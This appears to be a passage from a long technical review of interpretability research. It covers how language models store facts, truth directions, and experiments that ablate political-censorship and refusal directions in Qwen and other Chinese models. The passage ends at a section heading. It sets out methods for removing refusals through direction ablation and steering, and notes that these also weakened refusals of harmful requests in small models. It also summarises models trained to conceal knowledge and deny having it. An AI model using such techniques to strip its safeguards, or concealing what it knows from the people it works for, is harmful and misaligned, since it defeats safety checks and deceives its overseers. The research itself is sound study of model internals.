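These paths contained on average about five of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B and about seven of the 36 in Qwen3 8B. A third of the paths in Llama and 79 percent of those in Qwen skipped at least one layer. Hochman and colleagues found a second path that gave the same answer for about 80 percent of facts in both models. In Llama, the first path ended on average between layers 4 and 5, and the second near layer 14. For about a third of the prompts, the researchers could join the beginning of one path to the end of the other.

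It's unclear whether models use these alternative paths in ordinary operation. But removing a safety direction may disrupt a model's usual path of recall even if its answers stay accurate, because another path may supply them. This redundancy may also explain why the best layer for editing a fact often differs from the layer where tracing locates it.

### Dates and places

Every event has a date and a place, and a model could represent these along directions shared by all events instead of storing each separately. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested this on Meta's Llama 2 models with the names of about 40,000 places and 37,500 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000. They fitted linear probes to the activations at the last token of each name to predict a place's latitude and longitude or a person's year of death.

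In the 70-billion-parameter model, the probes explained 91 percent of the variation in coordinates and 84 percent of the variation in death years for names not used to train the probes. They explained 75 percent of the variation in publication dates for news headlines from 2010 to 2020. More complex, non-linear probes did little better. Prompting the model for the location or date also made little difference, which fits Geva and colleagues' finding that enrichment adds attributes whether or not they are relevant to the prompt.

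A probe like this could succeed even if the model represented only which country a place is in, because the probe could learn where each country is from its training data. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes with one country or century left out. On an error measure where random guessing scores 0.5, the error for places in Llama 2 70B rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the probe's training data left out their country. For historical figures, it rose only from 0.115 to 0.119 when the data left out their century. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction relative to others, but not in the right position.

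Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, compared the probes with a much simpler baseline built from static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which other words a word tends to appear with. The average of the vectors for the words in each name explained 50 to 59 percent of the variation in coordinates and 42 to 57 percent in death years. Llama 2 did considerably better, but mostly by putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country or century, every representation ordered places and people poorly. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish people and places that share a name, matched Llama 2 7B on death years.

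So the directions for dates and places may largely reflect the vocabulary of an era or region. The political-sensitivity direction could therefore overlap with a direction for place just because both are associated with China. Such an overlap would not involve the date or location of any particular event.

### Directions for truth

Researchers study truth value by comparing a model's activations for true and false statements. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions chosen to elicit common misconceptions. Li and colleagues joined each question to its true and false answers and ran the resulting 5,918 labelled pairs through LLaMA 7B. For each attention head, they trained a separate probe on four fifths of the pairs to predict from the head's output at the last token whether the answer was true. On the remaining fifth, the probes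 for many heads did no better than chance, while the best, for a head in layer 14, reached 83.3 percent accuracy.

The intervention changes only the K highest-ranked heads, and Li and colleagues settled on K = 48 of the model's 1,024. As the model writes each token, they replace the output x of each selected head with

x' = x + ασθ

where θ is that head's truth direction, σ is the standard deviation of activations along it, and α is the strength. The difference in means gave a better direction than the probe's own weights. It raised the score for answers that were both truthful and informative from 30.5 to 42.3 percent, compared with 34.8 for the probe's weights and 31.2 for a random direction. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the score doubled from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. The same directions also slightly improved accuracy on three other question sets, so they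 were not specific to TruthfulQA.

Individual neurons provide similar evidence. *Truth Neurons* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a search of six models for neurons that consistently supported the true answer over the false one in two-option TruthfulQA questions. Setting 37 such neurons to zero in Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy from 62 to 43 percent, while zeroing 37 random neurons had no effect. Because the neurons supported true answers across many subjects, Li, Cao and colleagues argue that the mechanism for truth differs from the storage of particular facts. However, guessing would give about 50 percent, so zeroing the neurons may have made the model more likely to choose misconceptions, or stopped it from giving usable answers to some questions.

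### More than one dimension

A single truth direction fails on negated sentences. In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed that truth occupies two dimensions, an account that Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, summarises and tests. One can write the activation for a statement as

h ≈ m + τg + τpq

where m is an average activation, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector g separates true from false in both kinds of sentence, whereas the effect of q reverses with negation.

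Suppose g = (1, 0) and q = (0, 1.5). The difference between true and false statements then points along g + q = (1, 1.5) for affirmative statements and g − q = (1, −1.5) for negated ones. Their dot product is negative (1 − 2.25 = −1.25), so a probe trained on affirmative statements would label true negated statements false. Vicidomini found this reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction learned from affirmative statements separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.98 on held-out affirmative statements but 0.08 on negated ones, far below chance. The general direction, g, scored 0.95 on the negated statements.

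Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, found that models do not represent "true" and "false" as opposite ends of one axis. They tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on true statements, false statements, and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A model cannot have learned whether the invented statements are true. Probes trained only on the labels "true" and "false" often confidently gave these statements one of the two labels. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore trained one probe to separate true statements from all others, a second for false statements, and a third for the invented ones.

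The cosines between the directions for "true" and "false" were less negative than −1, the value for exact opposites. The two directions had an effective rank of 1.93, where 1 would mean a single axis and 2 would mean two fully independent directions. Adding the "true" direction to activations changed the probability of correct answers more than that of random answers, so the models' outputs depend on this direction to some extent.

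The cosine between the true and false directions may differ from −1 partly because of how the probes define those directions. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 1), so that truth and falsehood are exact opposites. The mean of the true statements minus the mean of all others is (1.5, −0.5), and the same calculation for the false statements gives (−1.5, −0.5). Both directions point away from the invented statements, so their cosine is −0.8 instead of −1. The finding that models represent "neither" as a distinct case is therefore more reliable than the exact angle measured between true and false.

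### Whether the dimensionality depends on knowledge

Vicidomini also proposed that truth takes up more dimensions when a model hasn't learned the facts. In 14 models with up to about 3 billion parameters, he measured how well a single axis and a probe using the whole activation each separated true from false statements. A larger gap between their AUROC scores means that more of the information about truth lies off the axis. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gap was 0.051 for 45 pairs of well-known facts and 0.062 for a set where the model could reproduce only 32 percent of the facts, which is a small difference for so few pairs.

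Vicidomini reports that within each family of models the gap shrinks as knowledge grows. His own figures support this for some comparisons and contradict it for others:

| Models compared | Share of facts reproduced | Gap between full probe and single axis |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2: 1B, then 3B | 36%, then 42% | 0.141, then 0.118 |
| Qwen2.5: 1.5B, then 3B | 32%, then 38% | 0.062, then 0.051 |
| Qwen2.5: 0.5B, then 1.5B | 28%, then 32% | 0.057, then 0.062 |
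| Granite: 1B, then 3B | 26%, then 34% | 0.144, then 0.150 |
| Gemma 2 2B: chat version, then base | 34%, then 36% | 0.007, then 0.098 |

The mixture of facts had a much larger effect. When Vicidomini combined two different question sets, the gap in Qwen2.5-1.5B rose to 0.203. The best direction for truth evidently varies with the kind of statement. A direction estimated from statements about geography, for example, may measure truth poorly in statements about political history.

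His measurements also suggest that truth and content depend on partly different components. In all 14 models, attention output separated true from false statements better than MLP output did at the layer where truth was easiest to read. He took activations at the full stop ending each sentence, where attention has to bring in information from earlier tokens. Enrichment instead happens at the subject and depends mainly on MLPs in most of the models tested.

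### Recall without truth

A truth direction may track whether a statement agrees with what the model has learned, and what it has learned isn't always true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject. They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 factual prompts and divided the wrong answers into two kinds.

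An associated hallucination comes from a strong but misleading association, as when a model says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. An unassociated hallucination depends little on the subject, as when a model names Portland as the birthplace of someone it has no information about. Cheang and colleagues distinguished the two by blocking attention to the subject's tokens and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. If the change exceeded the average for correct answers, they counted the error as associated. Llama produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

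Associated hallucinations resembled correct answers inside the model. In both cases, much information flowed from the subject to the last token, but this similarity is partly a result of the method, because Cheang and colleagues used attention to the subject to sort the errors. Probes trained to separate correct answers from each kind of error provide better evidence. Using the last token's activation, probes for Llama reached an AUROC of 0.93 on unassociated hallucinations but only 0.69 on associated ones. For Mistral, the scores were 0.92 and 0.63. The activations still carry a weak signal of correctness, since 0.69 is above chance, but it is much less reliable than the signal of recall.

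Cheang and colleagues also tried refusal tuning, which trains a model to decline questions it would answer wrongly. The table gives the share of questions Llama declined afterwards. The training data for both versions also included 1,000 correct answers that the model was supposed to keep giving.

| Errors used to train refusal | Unassociated hallucinations declined | Associated hallucinations declined | Correct answers declined |
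|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unassociated | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
| 1,000 associated | 23.5% | 33% | not given |

After training on unassociated errors, the model declined questions that had led to associated errors about as often as questions it had previously answered correctly. It had learned to decline when it recalled little about the subject, which is closer to recognising an unfamiliar name than to detecting a falsehood. Associated errors were also most common for well-known subjects, making up 14 percent of answers about the most popular group and 1 percent of answers about the least popular.

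These results are compatible with the success of truth probes. A probe trained on statements such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" mostly has to detect which statement fits the model's associations. When an association is wrong, the probe would probably mark the wrong answer as true.

### Comparing safety with truth

A safety direction can overlap with a truth direction without involving any stored fact. Vicidomini's pairs of statements share a subject and differ in one word, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels most of what the model represents about the subject and leaves a direction with little information about any particular event. A high cosine similarity between this direction and the refusal direction would suggest that ablating the refusal direction might affect how the model classifies statements as true or false, but not that it would remove the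 stored year of the Tiananmen massacre.

Directions estimated from TruthfulQA may partly represent declining to answer, which would make them overlap with refusal for reasons unrelated to facts. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as a truthful answer, and increasing the strength of Inference-Time Intervention made LLaMA give that answer more often.

Conversely, a safety direction can be perpendicular to every known truth direction and still contain factual content, because a difference in means can pick up an event's city or year along with its sensitivity. Ablating such a direction at every token would interfere with enrichment. Ablating it only at the last prompt token would leave enrichment intact but could still disrupt answer extraction.

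Testing for damage to stored facts therefore requires asking the model to recall them, for example by completing "The Tiananmen Square massacre happened in the year". True-or-false questions on other subjects can show whether its general ability to judge statements has changed. Researchers also need to check the completions against the historical record instead of relying on a truth probe. If the model substitutes another event that it strongly associates with the prompt, its activations could look much like those for correct recall.

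## What happens to historical facts when a political-sensitivity direction is removed

Political censorship offers a good test of whether a model can lose a safety concept and keep its facts, because some Chinese models refuse or reframe questions about well-documented historical events. A researcher can remove the direction that marks a topic as politically sensitive and check the model's answers against the historical record. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank did this with four models and concluded that three of them store facts about an event separately from the political-sensitivity direction, while Qwen3-8B stores the two together. Qwen3-8B did fail in a distinctive way, but the experiment's design allows other explanations.

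### Prompts and probes

Frank wrote two sets of prompts. The first has 24 questions on six topics (Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang, Xi Jinping and the Communist Party, Hong Kong, and COVID-19), each with a matched control on a topic unrelated to the Party. The second has 32 questions on eight topics, ranging from neutral to provocative, each with a Western parallel. The parallel for Tiananmen is the 1970 Kent State shootings, in which the Ohio National Guard killed four students, and the parallel for Xinjiang is the internment of Japanese Americans. Frank used the first set to train probes and estimate directions, and the second mainly to test behaviour.

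Perfect accuracy on the training prompts is no evidence of a special representation of political sensitivity, because probes trained with shuffled labels also reached it, as did null probes that Frank trained on unrelated pairs of subjects, such as science and history or geography and music.

In a harder test, Frank trained each probe on five of the six topics and tested it on the sixth, so a probe that only recognised the word "Tiananmen" should fail on questions about Tibet. At the best layer, the probes averaged 97.9 percent for both Qwen3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, 93.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, and 91.7 percent for GLM-4-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu.

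These scores are somewhat inflated because Frank chose the best layer after seeing the results. The average scores over a range of layers fixed in advance were 78.8 percent for GLM-4, 83.3 percent for Phi-4-mini, and still 96.7 percent for Qwen3-8B. Each left-out topic also had only two to eight test prompts.

The result shows that the six topics share something that the controls lack, which Frank takes to be political sensitivity. But the topics are also all connected with China. Phi-4-mini scored as high as Qwen3-8B, although Frank treats it as a Western control that has not learned Chinese censorship. Its score could come from detecting Chinese politics as a subject, without marking that subject as forbidden. A direction estimated from the same prompts could also mix political sensitivity with Chinese politics as a subject.

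Frank uses these results to rank the evidence that a model represents a concept:

1. A probe separates its training prompts. With few prompts and thousands of dimensions, this is almost guaranteed.
2. The probe also works on a category left out of training, so the model represents something that the categories have in common.
3. Changing the direction changes the model's behaviour, so the direction has a causal role.
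4. The way the model fails after the change indicates what else the direction carries.

In Frank's view, most published probe studies stop at the first level. The claim about Qwen3-8B depends on the fourth level, where one failure can have several causes.

### Answers after ablation

Frank ablated the political-sensitivity direction in all four models and, for comparison, a safety direction estimated from harmful and harmless requests. For GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Phi-4-mini, the published percentages correspond to these counts, with the three models pooled:

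| Type of answer | No ablation | Political direction ablated | Safety direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Evasive | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Confabulated | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Not in these categories | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 32 | 32 |

None of these 96 answers replaced the event in the question with a different one. Confabulation was also slightly less common after political ablation than before.

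The results for Qwen3-8B were very different:

| Type of answer | Political direction ablated (96 answers) | Safety direction ablated (48 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong event | 39% | 0% |
| Right event, wrong date | 20% | 6% |
| Generic filler that loses the topic | 14% | 2% |
| Garbled | 19% | 15% |
| Refusal | 0% | 35% |
| Evasion | 1% | 23% |
| Partly factual | 0% | 13% |
| Accurate | 1% | 0% |

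With the political direction ablated, Qwen3-8B described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen. It described Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign of the 1950s, in which Mao invited criticism of the Party and then punished the critics. Frank argues that removing the marker "this is about Tiananmen" also removed the knowledge that the event took place in China in 1989 and involved student protests.

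Frank's text says that 72 percent of answers gave wrong events or wrong dates, but in the table these categories add up to 59 percent. The higher figure matches the table only if it includes generic filler, which brings the total to about 69 of 96 answers. Filler that drifts off topic is a failure, but it doesn't show that the model replaced true facts with false ones. Filler was also hard to identify. When two people independently classified 96 ablated answers, their agreement on this category was only 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The corrected figure of 59 percent is still far above the 6 percent under safety ablation.

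The 96 answers are also not independent, because Frank had far fewer than 96 sensitive questions and must have run the same ones repeatedly at different settings. If a few questions reliably produced Pearl Harbor, they could account for much of the 39 percent.

### Removing the signal or reversing it

All the Qwen3-8B answers come from the sweep described earlier, whose strengths of 2 to 20 reverse the political signal instead of removing it. The table doesn't separate the answers by strength. However, it contains no refusals after political ablation, and Frank reports that most refusals persisted at a strength of 2, so most of the answers probably come from higher strengths.

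Reversing the political direction could make the model describe the wrong events even if it stored the facts separately. Suppose readings along this direction average 10 on questions about censored topics and 2 on the controls. Exact removal would put a censored question at 0, close to the controls. A strength of 8 subtracts eight times the original reading, giving 10 − 80 = −70. The reading started 8 above the controls and is now 72 below them, which places the activation farther from Chinese politics along this direction than the controls are.

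If the controls were mostly about events in other countries, like the parallels in the second prompt set, that push could make the model treat a question about Tiananmen as one about a historical event elsewhere. Pearl Harbor and Waterloo both fit this explanation. The model might still have the facts about Tiananmen but fail to retrieve them because its activations now indicate another subject.

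*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also found that raising and lowering political features in Qwen3-8B has unequal effects. The study used a relative of the sparse autoencoder that compares two models and finds features present in only one of them. Several features specific to Qwen3-8B corresponded to official Chinese political narratives. Raising these features made the model respond to the prompt "What's on your mind?" with text in line with those narratives, but lowering them produced no interpretable behaviour. Pushing a feature below its normal range therefore does not necessarily produce the opposite effect of raising it, or make the model behave as if it lacked the concept.

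Frank's sweep does not include exact removal (a strength of 1), which would show much more directly whether removing the signal also removes the facts. Setting the component to its average on the controls would be an even better test.

### What else the direction may contain

Because Frank estimated the direction as a difference in means, it may combine a political flag with facts that the model represents separately. He guarded against a related problem by removing, before ablation, the direction's overlap with activations for mathematics, coding, reasoning, writing and safety. He did not include history or geography, so any part of the direction that carried an event's date or location remained. If he had added those subjects and ablation had still removed the censorship but left the facts intact, that would have shown that the two are separable in Qwen3-8B.

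The paper is also unclear about which prompts produced the most effective direction. Its methods section describes a direction estimated from all six topics, but a later passage attributes the removal of nearly all Tiananmen refusals to a "single-topic Tiananmen direction". A direction estimated only from questions about Tiananmen would almost certainly contain information about Tiananmen. A direction from the second, broader prompt set was much weaker, lowering refusals across that set's topics only from 23.6 to about 18.4 percent.

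The pattern of refusals in Qwen models may make this overlap hard to avoid. Frank later tested Qwen3-8B in English on 15 political subjects with eight questions each. It refused all eight questions on Tiananmen, one on Falun Gong, and none on the other thirteen subjects. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) found a similar concentration in an unmodified Qwen model, where 23 of the 26 refusals were among the 27 answers about 1989. When one event accounts for nearly all refusals, comparing refused and answered questions also largely compares that event with everything else. The overlap would then come from the available prompts, whether or not the model combines the two kinds of information.

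### The comparison with the safety direction

The safety ablation provides the strongest evidence that the confabulation was specific to the political direction. Both ablations garbled a similar share of Qwen3-8B's answers, 19 and 15 percent, but only the political ablation produced wrong events. General damage from a strong intervention is unlikely to cause this difference.

Among answers that made a factual claim (those in the accurate, partly factual, wrong-date and wrong-event categories), about 37 of 57 named the wrong event after political ablation, compared with none of nine after safety ablation. This comparison excludes refusals and evasions, which made up 58 percent of answers after safety ablation and so left the model less opportunity to name a wrong event. Nine answers is a small sample, but zero wrong events would be unlikely if the true rate were near two thirds.

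The comparison still has two weaknesses. First, interventions of equal strength may have moved the activations by different amounts. Questions about Tiananmen presumably have a larger component along a direction estimated from such questions than along one estimated from requests about hacking or violence. Frank does not report how far each intervention moved the activations. Second, the safety direction was probably a poor estimate, since it apparently came from only eight pairs of prompts. Its cosine with a later estimate from 120 pairs was between 0.19 and 0.44, depending on the model and layer.

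As further controls, Frank ablated directions for sentiment and formality and a random direction, each at six layers. These ablations changed Qwen3-8B's refusal rate by at most 2.8 percentage points, which shows that the effect on refusals was specific to the political direction. But Frank didn't report whether they made the model's factual answers less accurate, which a test of entanglement would need to measure.

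The safety ablation also provides little evidence about whether the facts survive. None of the answers it produced were fully accurate, and 13 percent were partly factual. Frank writes elsewhere in the paper that ablating the safety direction removes political censorship in Qwen3-8B, but the model still refused 35 percent of the questions and evaded 23 percent, so the ablation at most reduced censorship. The comparison therefore supports the narrower claim that pushing strongly against the political direction disrupts the recall of political events in a way that pushing against the safety direction does not. The model could store the facts along the political direction, or use it to identify which event the question is about. The direction could also contain factual information simply because of how Frank estimated it.

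### The other three models

Frank's conclusion depends on the contrast between Qwen3-8B and three models whose facts survived ablation, but those three had little censorship to remove. Before ablation, GLM-4 refused five of 48 prompts, Phi-4-mini three and DeepSeek-R1-Distill two. In the pooled table, ablating the political direction raised the number of accurate answers only from 15 to 17 of 32, a change that could easily be due to chance.

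DeepSeek-R1-Distill is the best comparison with Qwen3-8B because it censors political topics, mostly in Chinese. Human raters marked 78 percent of its Chinese answers as propaganda. GLM-4 answered 88 percent of the same questions accurately and produced no propaganda. GLM-4 still answered accurately after ablation, but this is weak evidence that it keeps a censorship flag separate from the facts, because it may have had hardly any flag to remove.

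Frank does not state the ablation strength used on the three models in the pooled table. If it was lower than in the Qwen3-8B sweep, the models may differ because of the intervention and not because of how they store facts. Even the same strength could have had less effect in GLM-4 and Phi-4-mini, where the political direction was less stable. When Frank re-estimated the direction from random resamples of the prompts, the new estimates had cosine similarities of 0.55 to 0.83 with the original in those two models, compared with more than 0.95 in Qwen3-8B from layer 12 onwards.

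The samples are also small, with 32 answers per condition and only about ten from each model. Small samples can be misleading. In another experiment in the paper, the model Kimi-K2 seemed to censor Chinese topics 88 percentage points more often than Western parallels when tested with eight prompts, but the difference fell to 9 points with 32 prompts.

Frank also tried to replicate the Qwen3-8B ablation, choosing its strength on one set of prompts and testing it on another. Before ablation, however, the model refused neither of the two Tiananmen questions reserved for testing, nor any of eight additional questions. It refused one of the eight after ablation at layer 6 and also after ablation at layer 24. Because there were no refusals to begin with, the test could not show that ablation removes them. It also counted only refusals, so it provides no independent evidence about the confabulation.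 Frank is the study's only author, and no other group appears to have repeated the Qwen3-8B test.

### The angle between political and safety directions

Frank also compared the political direction in each model with a safety direction estimated from 120 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. The cosine similarity between the two directions stayed between −0.03 and 0.07 in Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Phi-4-mini. In Yi-1.5-9B it was close to zero except in the early layers, where it was −0.14. In GLM-4 it was 0.93 at layer 6, then fell to about 0.5 in the middle layers and close to zero in the later layers.

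The GLM-4 result depends heavily on which political prompts are used. When Frank estimated the political direction from the 24 prompts in the second, broader set, the cosine at layer 6 was only 0.16, with a 95 percent interval from −0.16 to 0.30. The model may represent harmful requests and the narrower political questions similarly, but the result does not establish a general link between censorship and safety in GLM-4.

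Estimates from eight pairs of safety prompts were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, they gave cosines of up to 0.45, where the larger set never gave more than 0.06. In GLM-4, they gave −0.11 at layer 6 and missed the value of 0.93. Frank recommends using more safety prompts, but the second GLM-4 estimate shows that this can't correct for an unrepresentative set of political prompts.

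These measurements don't test whether facts and political flags overlap, because Frank compared the political direction with safety rather than with a direction for dates, places or events. They also don't predict which model confabulates. The political and safety directions are nearly perpendicular in Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Phi-4-mini, but of these only Qwen3-8B substituted other events. GLM-4, the only model with a high cosine between the two directions, did not. The only evidence for the claim that Qwen3-8B stores facts and political flags together is therefore its answers after ablation.

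### Other ways to remove political refusals from Qwen3

A better-estimated direction might remove political refusals without disturbing the facts. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, tested this on larger and smaller Qwen3 models, but not on Qwen3-8B. They report that a plain difference in means worked fairly well with one set of training prompts and poorly with a broader one. Frank cites their work as showing that political refusal resists standard ablation, which is a broader claim than they report.

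They counted propaganda and changes of subject as refusals, since Chinese models often avoid a question without openly declining it. A second model judged several answers to each prompt. They then compared activations for prompts that led to refusals with activations for prompts that led to real answers, and corrected the difference for ordinary variation:

v ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

where Δ is the difference in means, Σ is the covariance of activations on the answered prompts, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The formula gives less weight to dimensions that vary a lot among answered prompts. Suppose Δ = (2, 2), and the answered prompts have a variance of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Ignoring λ, the corrected direction is proportional to (0.5, 2), so it relies mostly on the second axis. If the first axis mainly reflected the subject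 of a prompt, the correction would remove much of that subject matter from the direction.

The best version also weighted each prompt by how confidently the judge classified it. The table shows results for an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The China-centred training set contrasts sensitive questions with 562 ordinary questions about China, while the broader set adds more political prompts, code, mathematics and general conversation.

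| Steering direction | Training prompts | Refusals on Chinese politics | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.4% | 99% |
| Difference in means | China-centred | 33.2% | 81% |
| Difference in means | Broader | 58.8% | 92% |
| Weighted and corrected | China-centred | 47.4% | 90% |
| Weighted and corrected | Broader | 23.8% | 99% |

The corrected direction from the broader set removed most political refusals and left refusals of harmful requests unchanged. But in smaller models, it also reduced refusals of harmful requests. In one with 4 billion parameters, these fell from 99 to 55 percent, while political refusals fell from 89 to 33 percent. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that small models use similar representations for all kinds of refusal.

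They also argue that refusal in the larger model is spread over many dimensions, because no small group of coordinates dominates the direction. But a single direction can have many small coordinates, so this doesn't show that refusal needs several directions.

The larger model's answer about Tiananmen is very different from those in Frank's sweep. It declined to answer without steering and suggested a more positive topic, but with steering it wrote a long timeline that began with the death of the reformist leader Hu Yaobang in April 1989 and continued through the hunger strike, martial law and the killings of 3 and 4 June. It got some details wrong, for example by listing the activist Chen Ziming, who lived until 2014, among the victims. Because the unsteered model gave no answer, it is impossible to tell whether steering caused these errors or exposed errors the model would have made anyway.

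The intervention was also much gentler than Frank's. It added small multiples of the direction at 16 layers, and the automatic search for settings never selected the option to remove the existing component first. Accuracy on a set of engineering questions still fell from 76.9 to 67.7 percent, though scores on health questions and school mathematics barely changed. García-Ferrero and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the political answers, so the timeline is a single example, but it shows that steering can remove refusal in a Qwen3 model while leaving it able to recall the event.

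### From detection to refusal

If a model detects a sensitive event in one step and produces a refusal in a later one, changing the later step might leave the facts intact. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looked for the attention heads that connect the two steps. In Qwen3-8B, a signal for political content is present by layers 15 and 16. A head in layer 17, which Frank calls the gate, attends to the sensitive words and writes a signal to the residual stream. Heads in layers 22 and 23, the amplifiers, then strengthen the tendency to refuse.

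To identify the gate, Frank swapped each candidate head's output between a sensitive prompt and its matched control. If a head helps trigger refusal, using its control output on the sensitive prompt should make an ordinary answer more likely, and the reverse swap should make one less likely. The layer 17 head had the strongest combined effect of the ten heads tested. Silencing it also weakened the amplifiers by 10.5 percent on average, compared with 3.9 percent for random heads at similar depths. Frank found comparable circuits in Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B.

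The gate is only a small part of the mechanism. In Qwen3-8B, swapping its output closed about 1 percent of the gap between sensitive prompts and controls, and the reverse swap had a smaller effect. In Phi-4-mini, 32 of 33 answers were still refusals after the gate alone was disabled, compared with 14 after a group of 26 heads was disabled. The decision therefore appears to depend on many components.

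This circuit suggests another explanation for the confabulation. The signal at layers 15 and 16 may largely represent what the question is about, and both refusal and factual recall may depend on it. Reversing that signal could disrupt both, even if they use different components afterwards. In that case, changing the gate and amplifier heads might remove refusals with less damage to factual recall. Frank did not check whether answers were accurate after changing these heads, so this remains untested.

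Another result in the circuit study is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim about Qwen3-8B. This time, Frank subtracted a fixed amount of the political direction at the detection layer, instead of an amount proportional to its component. As the amount grew, refusals on eight Tiananmen questions fell from eight to zero, and three AI judges classified the answers under strong subtraction as factual. One answer placed "significant political events" in Tiananmen Square, Beijing, in 1989. The year and city are right, but the wording is almost as evasive as the "political turmoil" that *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* found in the official account given by an unmodified Qwen model.

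Human raters checked only whether answers in this experiment were refusals, so the "factual" labels are less certain. The contrast with Pearl Harbor is still large, and reversing the political signal may not be enough to explain it. At layer 16, readings along the political direction were only about 6 to 8 in a small set of prompts, while refusals disappeared after Frank subtracted 35 units. If the units are comparable, this intervention also reversed the signal, but the model still identified the event. The later study used 120 prompt pairs on 15 subjects, so its direction may have contained less information specific to Tiananmen. Whatever the reason, Qwen3-8B can stop refusing to discuss the massacre and still give the correct year and place.

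## Whether censored models still hold the facts they do not state

If a single representation both stored a fact and suppressed it, training a model to suppress the fact should also damage the stored fact. Researchers can test this without locating representations in the network. They take a model that avoids a subject, change its prompts or training without supplying information about that subject, and check whether it then answers correctly. If it does, it must already have contained the facts.

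Training can produce a model that holds a fact but conceals it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Because the researchers deliberately trained in both the knowledge and the denial, this shows only that the two can coexist. Models from Chinese developers are a more natural test because they were not built for such an experiment.

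### Ninety questions on censored subjects

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested two Alibaba models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. They had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 subjects, from Tiananmen to COVID-19, and sampled five answers to each from Qwen3-32B. They kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 to test them. A refusal scored 50 out of 100 and a false answer close to zero, so the selection favoured questions that drew false answers over those the model always refused.

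To list the relevant facts, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored OpenAI model, and split the answers into single claims. They kept claims that appeared in at least three answers and passed a check by another model, which left more than 1,500 facts. For a question about what led to the detention of the dissident Liu Xiaobo in 2008, the facts include that Liu helped draft Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform, and that Czechoslovakia's Charter 77 inspired it.

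Each Qwen model answered every question ten times, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each answer stated, contradicted or omitted each fact. A fact counted as stated if more of the ten answers stated it than contradicted it. The table gives the results for several methods of drawing out the facts.

| Method | Qwen3-32B: stated | Qwen3-32B: contradicted | Qwen3-VL-8B: stated | Qwen3-VL-8B: contradicted |
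|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 22.2% | 26.5% | 43.8% |
| Refusal direction removed | 85.7% | 9.0% | 42.5% | 38.0% |
| Honesty steering | 84.9% | 9.9% | 39.5% | 37.0% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 77.3% | 16.6% | 73.2% | 20.2% |
| Truthful answers to other questions in the prompt | 85.9% | 8.3% | 49.7% | 37.9% |
| Plain text instead of the chat format | 85.1% | 7.5% | 60.9% | 22.1% |

The rise from 26.5 to 73.2 percent in the smaller model is the most striking result. The fine-tuning data consisted of conversations in which a model is asked whether its previous reply was honest and answers truthfully. None of the conversations dealt with the censored subjects (one concerns a student who wants to pass an English exam), and Qwen3-32B wrote the truthful answers, so the training could not have passed on facts from a Western model.

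Changing only the prompt gives even clearer evidence. It doesn't change the weights, so any facts a model then states correctly, beyond what it could guess, were already in them. When Casademunt and colleagues put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt, the share of facts that DeepSeek-R1-0528 stated rose from 26 to 92 percent. When they used plain text instead of the chat format, the share rose from 41 to 92 percent for MiniMax-M2.5 and from 40 to 81 percent for Qwen3.5-397B.

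Many of the gains came from methods that had little to do with honesty. Filling the prompt with random conversations also made Qwen3-32B more truthful, as did fine-tuning it on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that such methods weaken the censorship instead of encouraging truthfulness. But fine-tuning on Alpaca questions with new answers written by a DeepSeek model brought no improvement, so the original answers may have conveyed a less official point of view. Adding random noise to the activations did little, which suggests that not every disturbance weakens the censorship.

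### Removing refusal and steering towards honesty

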